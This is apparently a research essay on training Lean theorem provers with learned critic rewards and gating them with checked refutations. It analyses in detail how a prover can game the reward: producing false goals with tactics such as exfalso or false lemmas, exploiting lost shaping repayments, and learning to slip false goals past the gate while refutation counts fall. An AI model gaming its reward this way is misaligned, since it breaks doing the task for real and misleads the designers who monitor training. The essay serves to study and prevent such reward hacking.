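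Labelling hard true goals as bad can do considerable harm, as Lample and colleagues found when they gave 0 to every unsolved goal. Aristotle's requirement of significant effort should reduce wrong labels, but it can't eliminate them. The labels also go out of date as the prover improves. When the Harmonic Team run Aristotle at large scale, they retrain the model between rounds on records of its own searches, which may correct some labels when Aristotle finally proves a lemma.

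Sadi also tried artificially damaged proof states and states from failed searches as negative examples. A critic trained on the damaged states gave an average score of 0.966 and removed only two branches in a test on 100 theorems. With states from failed searches, the average score fell to 0.697 and the critic removed 35 branches. The number of theorems the prover solved barely changed, rising from 50 to 51.

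Many of the "bad" states from failed searches were probably provable, because every theorem in the benchmark is true and safe tactics keep a true goal true. Sadi didn't refute any of these states.

Sadi's first critic design took the prover's internal representation of a state as its input, and it gave nearly every state a score close to 1. Sadi concludes that a model trained only to propose tactics doesn't record whether a goal is solvable, and suggests training one model from the start to both propose tactics and score goals. Aristotle trains one model to do both.

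No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of training a critic on refuted goals. The Harmonic Team describe their mixture of training examples but don't compare it with any other. Lample and colleagues compared labelling rules, but their prover never refuted a goal.

A fairly simple experiment that is still missing would train three critics on the same proved goals and the same number of negatives. The negatives would be only refuted goals for the first critic, only unresolved goals for the second and half of each for the third. The sibling test would then compare the critics on new theorems. The test should include some unsafe tactics that never appeared in training, because a critic could otherwise pass by recognising the traces that `clear` or `exfalso` leaves.

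### Can a language model see that a goal is false?

One large project suggests that even a capable language model, without special training, does not reliably notice when a goal it reads is false. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) describe formalising a large part of statistical learning theory in about 30,000 lines of Lean, over roughly 500 hours of supervised work. People planned the proofs, and Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, wrote most of the Lean.

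Three false statements got through several rounds in which the AI reviewed its own work:

- One bounded how quickly a covering number can grow. The covering number N(ε) is the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover a set. The hypothesis guaranteed that N(ε) is finite for every ε, but this puts no limit on the ratio N(ε)/N(2ε).
- One was an "either P or Q" statement in which both sides fail for certain parameter values.
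- One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve. This works if the curve only rises or only falls and the rectangle is as tall as its higher end. It can fail for other curves. For example, x(1 − x) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so a rectangle as tall as either end has no area, but the area under the curve is 1/6.

In each case the agent kept reporting `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and proposed increasingly drastic restructurings of the proof. Zhang and colleagues report that the statements themselves were wrong, which only a person discovered, by constructing explicit counterexamples. They recommend checking every nontrivial inequality for counterexamples and treating a persistent `sorry` as a reason to re-examine the statement as well as the proof.

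Three cases don't give an error rate, because the paper doesn't count the false statements that the agent caught. But they show behaviour that a reward designer should worry about. The agent's proofs kept failing, which was strong evidence that something was wrong, but it assumed the fault was in the proofs rather than the statements.

Some provers must state directly whether a goal is provable. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan that splits a theorem into a tree of lemmas. For each lemma, the model must write some Lean code and then conclude "PROVABLE" or "UNPROVABLE". If it answers "UNPROVABLE", the search abandons that lemma and deletes the unfinished work below it. The model doesn't have to give a counterexample or prove the negation.

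Under its instructions, the model should also answer "UNPROVABLE" when a lemma merely restates an earlier one in a loop, and such a lemma can be true. So these verdicts would make poor labels for refuted goals, even if the model followed the instructions exactly.

Another instruction forbids the model from introducing false lemmas to derive a contradiction when it finds its target unprovable. Lean would accept such a reduction, leaving the search with a plan that looks sound but depends on a lemma that cannot be proved.

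The lemma search raised the share of problems solved on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, from 31.7% to 41.5% with the same budget. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* credits the repeated splitting of lemmas into simpler ones. It doesn't report how accurate the verdicts were or how the search performed without them, so they could have helped a lot, made no difference or lowered the score.

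Opus 4.5 dates from late 2025, and stronger models probably miss fewer false statements, but there seem to be no published figures from later in 2026 on how often newer models recognise a false goal by reading it. The sibling test would also work for these models if they were asked for a score or verdict in place of a trained critic's.

### Why no critic can be right about every goal

However good models become, some errors will remain. Suppose someone offers a critic that always finishes, always gives the same goal the same score, and is supposed to score provable goals above a threshold and all other goals below it. One can then write a program D that works like this:

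1. D runs the critic on the goal "D eventually stops". (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own code.)
2. If the score is above the threshold, D loops forever.
3. Otherwise, D stops.

The critic is wrong whether it gives a high or a low score. If the score is high, D never stops, so the goal is false. If the score is low, D stops, and Lean can prove the goal by following D's steps. This is essentially Alan Turing's 1936 argument that no program can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

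The argument also covers critics that search for proofs or counterexamples before they answer. Building a better critic doesn't help, because one can write a new D for it. A critic can avoid the problem only by sometimes declining to answer, as a falsity check does when it leaves a goal unresolved.

But D's goal contains the code of the critic that judges it, and such goals don't come up when proving an inequality. The argument shows that every critic misjudges some goal, but it doesn't give a minimum error rate for ordinary goals. For some classes of goals, such as those in linear arithmetic, a program can be right every time.

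*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* makes a similar point about learned provers in general. Real problems come from libraries and benchmarks that reuse the same definitions and proof patterns, so a scorer can be accurate on the goals it actually meets even though theorem proving is intractable in the worst case. The paper proves a bound for a prover that always picks the tactic with the highest score. In its simplest form, it is

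loss in success probability ≤ 2 × ε × L

Here ε is the largest scoring error on the goals and tactics the prover encounters, and L is the average number of steps before it finds a proof or runs out of budget. The loss is relative to the best possible prover with the same budget. If ε is 0.01 and L is 10, the loss is at most 0.2.

A single false goal with a score of 0.9 makes the bound uninformative, because ε is the largest error, not the average, and is therefore at least 0.9. The bound also assumes that the training examples cover everything the prover encounters. If the critic is trained only on finished proofs, this assumption fails as soon as the search reaches a false goal.

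The paper warns that the guarantee can stop holding when a new prover moves outside the region that the training data cover. Training on a critic's reward is meant to change the prover, which may start to use tactics that were rare when the designer tested the critic. The designer therefore needs to repeat the sibling test during training, using goals that the current prover reaches.

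## Making the critic's reward depend on a falsity check

Suppose a critic scores the goal x > 1 ⊢ x² > 1 at 0.40. The tactic `exfalso` replaces it with the false goal x > 1 ⊢ False, which the critic scores at 0.75. (The scores and rewards in this example are invented.) If each tactic's reward is the rise in the critic's score, `exfalso` gets 0.35 even though it leaves a goal that can't be proved. `by_contra h` would lead to a short proof, but if the critic scores the goal it leaves at 0.60, it gets only 0.20, so the prover learns to prefer `exfalso`.

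A falsity check can cancel the 0.35. The reward can also subtract the 0.35 from the prover's total later, which needs no check. Subtracting it later is worth trying first because it adds almost no overhead, but it is easy to get wrong.

### Potential-based shaping

A shaping reward is an extra payment for intermediate steps, on top of the reward for finishing the task. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of shaping that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. In the form that Kim and Yun give, each step earns

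γΦ(after) − Φ(before)

Φ is the potential, a number attached to each state of the proof, and the critic's score can serve as this number. γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. We set γ to 1, which means no discounting, to keep the arithmetic simple. The potential must return to 0 when an attempt ends, whether or not it produced a proof.

| Attempt | First tactic earns | Rest of the attempt earns | Sum |
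|---|---|---|---|
| `exfalso`, then no proof | 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35 | 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 | −0.40 |
| `by_contra h`, then a proof | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0 − 0.60 = −0.60 | −0.40 |

Every score along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only the starting score remains, so the sum is −0.40 on every path. If a finished proof earns 1, the two attempts total −0.40 and 0.60, which differ by 1, as they would with no shaping.

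So a critic that rates false goals highly can't make a proof attempt that reaches one the best choice. It can still slow learning, because the guarantee covers only which behaviour earns the most reward in the end, not how quickly the prover finds it.

### How the repayment gets lost

Training code normally stops an attempt after a fixed number of tactics. Unless a final reward term then returns the potential to 0, any gain up to that point stays in the attempt's total reward, including the 0.35 from `exfalso`.

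That can easily beat honest work. Suppose a sensible approach finishes the proof with probability p, for a total of 0.60, and otherwise runs out of steps at a goal with a score of 0.45, for a total of 0.05. Its average reward is

0.60p + 0.05(1 − p)

This is less than 0.35 whenever p is below about 0.55. So the prover would get more reward by ruining its proof on every theorem it proves in fewer than about 55% of attempts, which are the theorems it most needs to practise.

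Using different discounts for learning and shaping causes a similar problem. Suppose the learning algorithm uses γ = 0.95 but the shaping rewards omit γ. If the attempt ends 20 steps after `exfalso` with the score still at 0.75, the final deduction of 0.75 is discounted to only 0.27 in the return for `exfalso`. The tactic then gets a net shaping reward of 0.08, when it should get −0.40.

The later deduction must also count against the tactic that caused the problem. Some training methods score a tactic by its return, the sum of all the rewards that follow it. Others use only the tactic's own reward, so `exfalso` keeps its 0.35 even if the code resets the potential correctly, because the loss of 0.75 is assigned to the last tactic.

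### Lean's acceptance as a reward

Kim and Yun judge each tactic by its own reward because they found that using returns made training unstable. The rewards come from Lean instead of a critic. Every tactic in a successful proof gets 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and the failing tactic and everything after it get −0.10. They then subtract from each reward the share of attempts at the same theorem that succeeded.

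Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, and another begins with `exfalso` and then fails on an arithmetic tactic. `exfalso` gets −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30, and the arithmetic tactic gets −0.35. The whole attempt also gets a penalty for failing. So in a failed proof, `exfalso` never gets a positive reward for being accepted by Lean, only a slightly smaller penalty. But this means the tactic that made the goal false gets a smaller penalty than the tactic that then had no chance of proving it.

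Kim and Yun trained a 7-billion-parameter prover called STP-Lean and tested it on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 32 and with 64 attempts per problem.

| Training | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Reward for finished proofs only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
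| With tactic rewards | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| With tactic rewards, −0.10 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| With tactic rewards, judged by returns | 55.3 | 57.5 | 18.1 | 18.6 |

Tactic rewards did better than rewarding only finished proofs on three of the four measures. The version with equal penalties is more informative about false goals, since it gives Lean-accepted steps no advantage over errors. It still beat rewarding only finished proofs on miniF2F, so something other than favouring accepted steps seems to account for much of that gain. It did worse on ProofNet, but one percentage point there is only about two problems.

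Part of the gain may come from where Kim and Yun apply the reward. They attach it to the first token of each tactic, which is usually part of the tactic's name. Spreading it over all the tokens lowered the miniF2F results to 56.3% and 57.8%.

They also interpret their rewards as potential-based shaping, working backwards from the end of each attempt to find a potential that would produce the same rewards. The 1999 guarantee doesn't carry over, and they don't claim that it does. A successful proof with four tactics has a total reward of 4, so its starting potential must be −4. A failed attempt with three accepted tactics and one error has a total reward of −0.25, so its starting potential must be 0.25. Both attempts start from the same theorem, but a valid potential function can give that theorem only one value.

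Lean's error report also doesn't show whether the remaining goal is true, so an accepted step that makes the goal false gets the same −0.05 as one that makes no progress.

### Paying for progress only in finished proofs

The safest way to reward intermediate steps is to wait until the proof is complete. Every goal in a finished proof has been proved, so none of them was false. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such a reward in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*. A failed proof gets a fixed amount, while a successful one gets a fixed amount plus up to three terms that depend on the number of tactics, how powerful they are, and how many goals each tactic closes.

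For a tactic that starts with g goals and leaves g′, the last of these terms is

max(0, 1 − g′/g)

Suppose the prover introduces the false lemma x ≤ x² with `have`, which leaves two goals, and then proves the main goal from the lemma. The number of goals falls from two to one, so this term is worth 0.5. An unconditional reward would include that 0.5, but Ji and colleagues' reward does not, because the remaining goal is the false lemma and the proof can never be finished.

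Their extra terms made little difference. On miniF2F, with 32 attempts, the original model solved 63.1% of problems, and training on success and failure alone raised that to 68.4%. Adding the terms one at a time gave 69.2% for the number of tactics, 68.0% for their power and 67.2% for the goals closed, each within one to three problems of the 68.4% result. Ji and colleagues concluded that the plain reward was sufficient, but they think finer rewards deserve more work.

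This approach does not distinguish between failures. An attempt that ended one lemma short of a proof gets the same reward as one that began with `exfalso`. Their learning algorithm also needs at least one success and one failure among its 24 attempts at a theorem, so they trained only on theorems that the model had solved in one to four of eight tries. They note that such theorems become scarce as the model gets stronger. The main reason to want a critic's reward is that the prover otherwise learns nothing from theorems it never solves.

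### A gate, step by step

A gate gives each goal the critic's reward unless a falsity check refutes the goal. The steps below order the checks by how much compute they take.

1. Test the theorem itself before training on it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, describe a Lean prover for claims about programs, and random tests found counterexamples to 47 of the 427 claims in their benchmarks. If a theorem is already false, its subgoals say nothing about which tactic did the damage.
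2. Compare the goals before and after each tactic. If the step was safe, skip the check.
3. After an unsafe step, try stored counterexamples first, as LIPS does, and then ordinary testing for a second or two.
4. If testing finds nothing and the goal lies in a decidable fragment, run the decision procedure.
5. If the goal is still unresolved, try to prove its negation within a fixed budget.
6. If any subgoal is refuted, cancel the tactic's credit, however well the other subgoals score.

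Only a refutation that Lean has confirmed should count.

Refuting a goal does not change the value of its parent goal or the credit given to the tactics that led to the parent. If the refutation lowered the parent's training label, the critic would learn to give good goals low scores merely because the prover once tried a bad tactic on them.

The gate withholds the reward for goals that share a metavariable until a tactic fixes its value. It can then check the remaining goals and set the reward. A refutation at this stage counts against the choice of value. If the attempt ends with the metavariable still open, the goals are unresolved.

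Sometimes a later step reveals a false goal that the check missed. Suppose the check misses the false goal n + k ≤ m + k left by `clear h₀`. The prover then runs `induction k`, and a test refutes the base case n + 0 ≤ m + 0. Induction is safe here, so the goal before it must have been unprovable too. The gate should follow the chain upwards through safe steps until it reaches an unsafe one, and cancel the credit for that step, which here is `clear h₀`, not `induction k`. If the chain reaches the theorem without meeting an unsafe step, the theorem itself is unprovable and doesn't belong in the training set. This is easier if the code computes the rewards after the attempt has ended.

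### Zero reward or a penalty

Cancelling the credit could mean giving a reward of zero or a negative reward. A reward of zero may still favor false goals, because critics often lower the score after a case split, which leaves more to prove. Suppose a correct split lowers the score from 0.40 to 0.30. It earns −0.10, while `exfalso` gets 0, so the prover would still do better by replacing the goal with a false one.

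A large penalty has the opposite problem. When a goal says that some number exists, a prover that is still learning will often name the wrong one. Suppose it is right one time in four. If the right number earns 0.30 and a wrong one costs 0.40, the average is

0.25 × 0.30 − 0.75 × 0.40 = −0.225

The prover would learn to avoid naming numbers, although it can't prove the theorem without doing so. If wrong numbers earn a reward of zero, the average reward is 0.075, so the prover keeps trying.

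With potential-based shaping, a less arbitrary penalty is to set the potential of a refuted goal to 0. `exfalso` then immediately receives a reward of 0 − 0.40 = −0.40, with no further deduction at the end. The whole attempt still totals −0.40, the same as any other failed attempt, so the prover has no extra reason to avoid unsafe tactics. But the penalty now falls on the tactic that caused it, which helps most with methods that judge each tactic by its own reward.

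Replacing the 0.35 with zero would be a mistake under this scheme. If the attempt stopped at the refuted goal with its potential already set to zero, the total would be 0, which is better than the −0.40 for an ordinary failure. The prover could then avoid the penalty for failing by producing a goal that the gate can refute.

The gated potential must also be the same each time the prover reaches the same goal, so the code should use a fixed random seed for any tests or store each verdict. If a tactic leaves several independent goals, the code can multiply their potentials, as Lample and colleagues do with their critic's scores.

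### An example with 1,000 goals

In an illustrative example, a prover's unsafe tactics produce 1,000 goals, of which 300 are false. For simplicity, the critic scores every goal at 0.6, and training uses that score as the reward. Without a falsity check, false goals receive 300 × 0.6 = 180 units of reward, or 30% of the total.

Suppose the checks refute 180 of the false goals and miss 120. False goals then receive 120 × 0.6 = 72. That is 60% less than before but still about 15% of the total.

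The cost depends very much on which check does the work:

| Check | Goals checked | Seconds per goal | Goals refuted | Seconds per refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 1,000 | 1 | 120 | 8 |
| Decision procedures | 200 | 5 | 30 | 33 |
| Proof of the negation | 680 | 60 | 30 | 1,360 |

The decision procedures also prove that the other 170 goals they handle are true, so these need no further check. The three stages take about 12 hours of computing time, 95% of which goes to attempts to prove negations. Skipping those attempts would raise the reward given to false goals from 72 to 90. Many designers would accept that increase and run the prover only on a random sample of goals.

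After all three stages, 650 goals are unresolved, of which 530 are true and 120 are false. Halving the reward for unresolved goals takes 36 units from the false ones and 159 from the true ones. It doesn't help separate false goals from hard true ones, since both lose half.

A milder discount would match the chance that an unresolved goal is false, which is 18% here. In practice, a designer wouldn't know that figure and would have to estimate it by checking a sample with much more effort. Without that estimate, I expect giving full reward to do less harm than guessing a discount, provided the final reset is there to recover what the gate misses.

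### False goals that are hard to refute

Once the gate is running, training favours the false goals that it misses. Suppose a prover produces false goals in two ways. It uses `exfalso` on consistent hypotheses, which the gate always catches, and it proposes false inequality lemmas, which the gate catches one time in five. Either move earns a reward of 0.35 if the gate misses it and 0 otherwise. `exfalso` now earns 0, but the false lemmas still earn 0.28 on average. If an honest step earns 0.10, training will push the prover towards false lemmas.

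Suppose that after more training the prover again produces 300 false goals among 1,000, but the gate refutes only 60 of them, down from 180. The total reward for false goals doubles, from 72 to 144, but the drop in logged refutations could make it look as if the prover had learned to avoid them.

A falling refutation count therefore needs an independent test. The designer could keep one strong check out of the reward and run it on a random sample from each round of training. If this check still finds as many false goals while the gate finds fewer, the prover is learning to get past the gate. Potential-based shaping also helps, because the final reset takes back the reward for a false goal even if no check has refuted it.

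The check can also improve along with the prover. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trains a model to find counterexamples and scores its answers with a program. The more detailed of its two reward schemes awards up to 0.25 for satisfying the hypotheses, 0.65 for violating the conclusion and 0.10 for the right format. It deducts 0.30 if the model gives up and 1 if the program can't read the answer.

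The partial credit is suitable for training, as in *Learning to Disprove*, but not for a pass/fail check on falsity. For the true theorem n ≤ m ⊢ n + k ≤ m + k, the values n = 1, m = 0 and k = 0 would receive 0.75, even though they violate the hypothesis and so are not a counterexample.

The training statements in that work are all false, which is why giving up is always penalized. But most of the goals that reach a gate may be true, and giving up on those is correct. A model that never gives up wouldn't cause wrong refutations, since Lean checks its answers, but it would waste a lot of time.

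### The closest published systems

No published system appears to combine a learned critic's reward with a checked refutation. The two closest systems each have only one of these components.

Goedel-Code-Prover has the checked refutation. Its model breaks a claim about a program into lemmas and earns a reward for the breakdown before anyone has proved the lemmas. Li and colleagues define the reward for splitting a goal G as

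S = v × max(0, 1 − d/d(G))

Here d(G) is the number of logical and program operators in G, and d is a smoothed version of the largest such count among the lemmas. The gate v is 1 if Lean accepts the proof of G from the lemmas and random testing finds no counterexample to any lemma, and 0 otherwise.

In their example, a goal with 18 operators splits into lemmas with 7 and 8, and the reward is a little under 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56. Their example of a false lemma is that a list is empty and has a positive length. If this lemma counts as five operators, its reward without the test would be about 0.72, higher than that of the sensible split. The operator count favors short false goals as a learned critic does, though it isn't learned itself, and the test directly addresses this weakness.

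Training with the gate didn't stop the prover from proposing lemmas that the same gate could refute. In 32% to 46% of test search runs, depending on the benchmark, the trained prover proposed at least one lemma that random testing refuted. The share of false lemmas is lower, because a run can include many splits.

Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the share of claims proved on the Verina benchmark from 66.1% to 68.8% with 32 runs per claim, and by 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points across the four budgets tested. Li and colleagues had the resources for only one training run and say it doesn't establish statistical significance. They also introduced the whole reward at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the gate.

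False lemmas can also enter the training set, because the lemmas from successful splits become new training problems. If a false lemma survives testing, the split that produced it earns a reward, and the lemma may then use up more effort as an unsolvable problem.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance system in which one model turns an ordinary written proof into a sketch, a Lean proof that relies on unproved lemmas. A language model serves as the learned critic and rates the sketch, but first another model tries to prove or refute each lemma in ordinary language. If that model judges any lemma invalid, the sketch fails. The reward is 1 if the sketch has at least three lemmas, passes Lean's check and has a rating of 0.7 or more, and −1 otherwise.

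Chen and colleagues report that refuting lemmas in ordinary language takes fewer resources than using a theorem prover. It can also handle goals that no testing tool can run. The instructions account for Lean's conventions, such as x/0 = 0, which can make a familiar-looking statement false.

But the verdict is the model's opinion, and Lean doesn't check it. The model may answer "Incorrect" because it found a counterexample or because it thinks the statement doesn't follow from the definitions, so a sketch could lose its reward over a true lemma that is hard to prove. A sketch with a false lemma also gets the same −1 as a sound sketch with only two lemmas. When Seed-Prover 1.5 later works on a theorem, its Lean prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma formally, and a disproof sends the sketch back for revision. Those formal disproofs could give the reward the falsity check it lacks, but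 they would take more compute.

### The case against a gate

The usual objection to the check is its computing time, nearly all of which went to proving negations in the 1,000-goal example. Testing is fast enough to run after every unsafe step, and every attempt that reaches the same goal can reuse one stored verdict. When time is short, it makes sense to drop the negation proofs and keep the gate.

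Narrow coverage is a harder problem. Testing and decision procedures work well for arithmetic and programs, but poorly for abstract algebra or infinite sets. Gating the reward on these checks would therefore make it more accurate in some subjects and leave it unchanged in others. One could limit this problem by rewarding the critic only for goals that at least one check can handle, and relying on finished proofs for the rest. But that would give up the critic's help in subjects where proofs are often hard to find.

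A prover trained only on final outcomes also learns to avoid false goals, since it is never rewarded for one, but it learns slowly. If an attempt with 20 tactics fails, an outcome-only method such as the one Kim and Yun used for comparison treats all 20 as equally responsible, and the prover needs many more attempts to discover that the fourth caused the failure. A refutation can identify that tactic after one attempt. This is a reason to make the reward depend on a falsity check only if refutations are common enough to matter, and no experiment has measured how much faster a prover learns with them.

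The best evidence against making the critic's reward depend on a falsity check is that strong provers can be trained without any reward from a critic. Seed-Prover 1.5's main prover gets a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepts and −1 for anything else. Its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90% during training. After training, it solved 359 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench on its own, and the full system, with sketches, solved 580. *Aristotle* has a critic but uses it to guide the search. The model that proposes tactics learns only from proofs the search finds, so a high score for a false goal can waste search time but doesn't become a reward.

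These results make outcome-only training the natural default. They are limited, however, because Ji and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both chose training problems that their models could already solve at least some of the time. Chen and colleagues did use a gate for the model that writes sketches, where waiting for a full proof of every lemma would take a lot of compute. Li and colleagues gate the same kind of step. A gate seems better suited to planning a proof than to choosing individual tactics, because the outcome of a plan arrives so late.

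A middle course is to reward subgoals only after they are proved. *Aristotle* turns the proofs of intermediate goals into separate training examples, as if each goal were its own theorem. Li and colleagues mention ProD-RL, an earlier Isabelle prover trained with rewards for lemmas that are both correct and new. Neither approach can reward a false goal, so neither needs a falsity check. But the prover may collect rewards for easy lemmas that don't help prove the theorem, which is presumably why *Aristotle* filters out trivial proofs and ProD-RL requires new lemmas. True goals that are too hard for the prover still earn no reward, so the critic's estimate remains the only signal for them.
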